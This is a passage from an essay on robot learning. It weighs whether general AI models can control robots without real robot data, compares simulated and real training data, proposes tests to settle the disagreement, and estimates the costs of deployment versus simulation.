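If Vedder is right, Astra learned from real robot data before it could do much on a robot, which is the order that both Vedder and Levine expect. If *JustRUA* is right, general training is enough for simple tasks, and a robot may need much less data of its own than Goldberg's 100,000 years. The improvement from GPT-5.5 to Astra fits either account, since Astra was also much better at 3D modeling. In July 2026, before Astra, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) found that general models without robotics training completed at most 5.5% of simulated tasks when they controlled an arm directly. Training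 one copy of a model with robot data and another without it would show how much that data contributes.

Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that OpenAI has since moved its robotics researchers to other teams. The move suggests that the company expects its general models to control robots, but it doesn't show that they can do so without robot data.

Astra may be more useful as a source of synthetic data than as a controller. Williams expects roboticists to use it to generate simulations and training data. In one early attempt, Yang and colleagues had Astra produce simulated demonstrations for a humanoid, but it often paused and retried movements. Many demonstrations lasted more than a minute, compared with about 30 seconds for a person. The policy trained on them hesitated in a similar way on the real robot.

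### What would settle the disagreement?

The dispute over contact physics concerns tasks such as threading a cable, where small errors can cause failure. A model pretrained on InternData-A1's synthetic data matched one pretrained on real data at folding clothes and unscrewing bottle caps, but both were then trained on real demonstrations of those tasks. A stricter test would train one policy only in simulation and another on real demonstrations, then run each a few hundred times on real objects that nobody had measured for the simulator. If the policy trained in simulation matched the other on delicate tasks, Levine's case for real data would be much weaker. If it kept falling short until it was trained on a little real contact data, Vedder's plan would need more real practice than it now includes.

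To test whether variety can replace accuracy, a team could keep a simulator's physics fixed and train on ten times as many objects, rooms and friction values. It could then keep the variety fixed and improve the physics. If *MolmoB0T*'s argument is right, success on real robots will keep rising as variety increases. If success instead levels off, then rises when the physics improves, that would show that the policies had learned the simulator's mistakes.

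Whether deployment can supply data faster than simulation improves depends partly on cost. About 120,000 robots, each working 20 hours a day, could record the 876 million hours in Goldberg's estimate in a year. Levine told Patel that a research robot cost $400,000 in 2014 and that Physical Intelligence now pays about $3,000 for an arm, so 120,000 single arms would cost $360 million. But an operator for every arm, at $30 an hour, would add about $26 billion. Deployment on this scale is affordable only if the robots need little help or customers pay for their work. Simulating the same number of hours would cost about $220 million at InternData-A1's computing cost of about 25 cents an hour, not counting the labor of building the scenes.

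Either route can therefore supply the hours of data, but their value depends on how much each hour improves a robot somewhere new. Practice made π\*0.6 faster and more reliable, but Physical Intelligence tested each specialist in the setting where it had practiced. For Levine's plan to work, experience from robots in some homes and workplaces would have to raise success in others where no robot has worked, and by more per dollar than new simulated data does.
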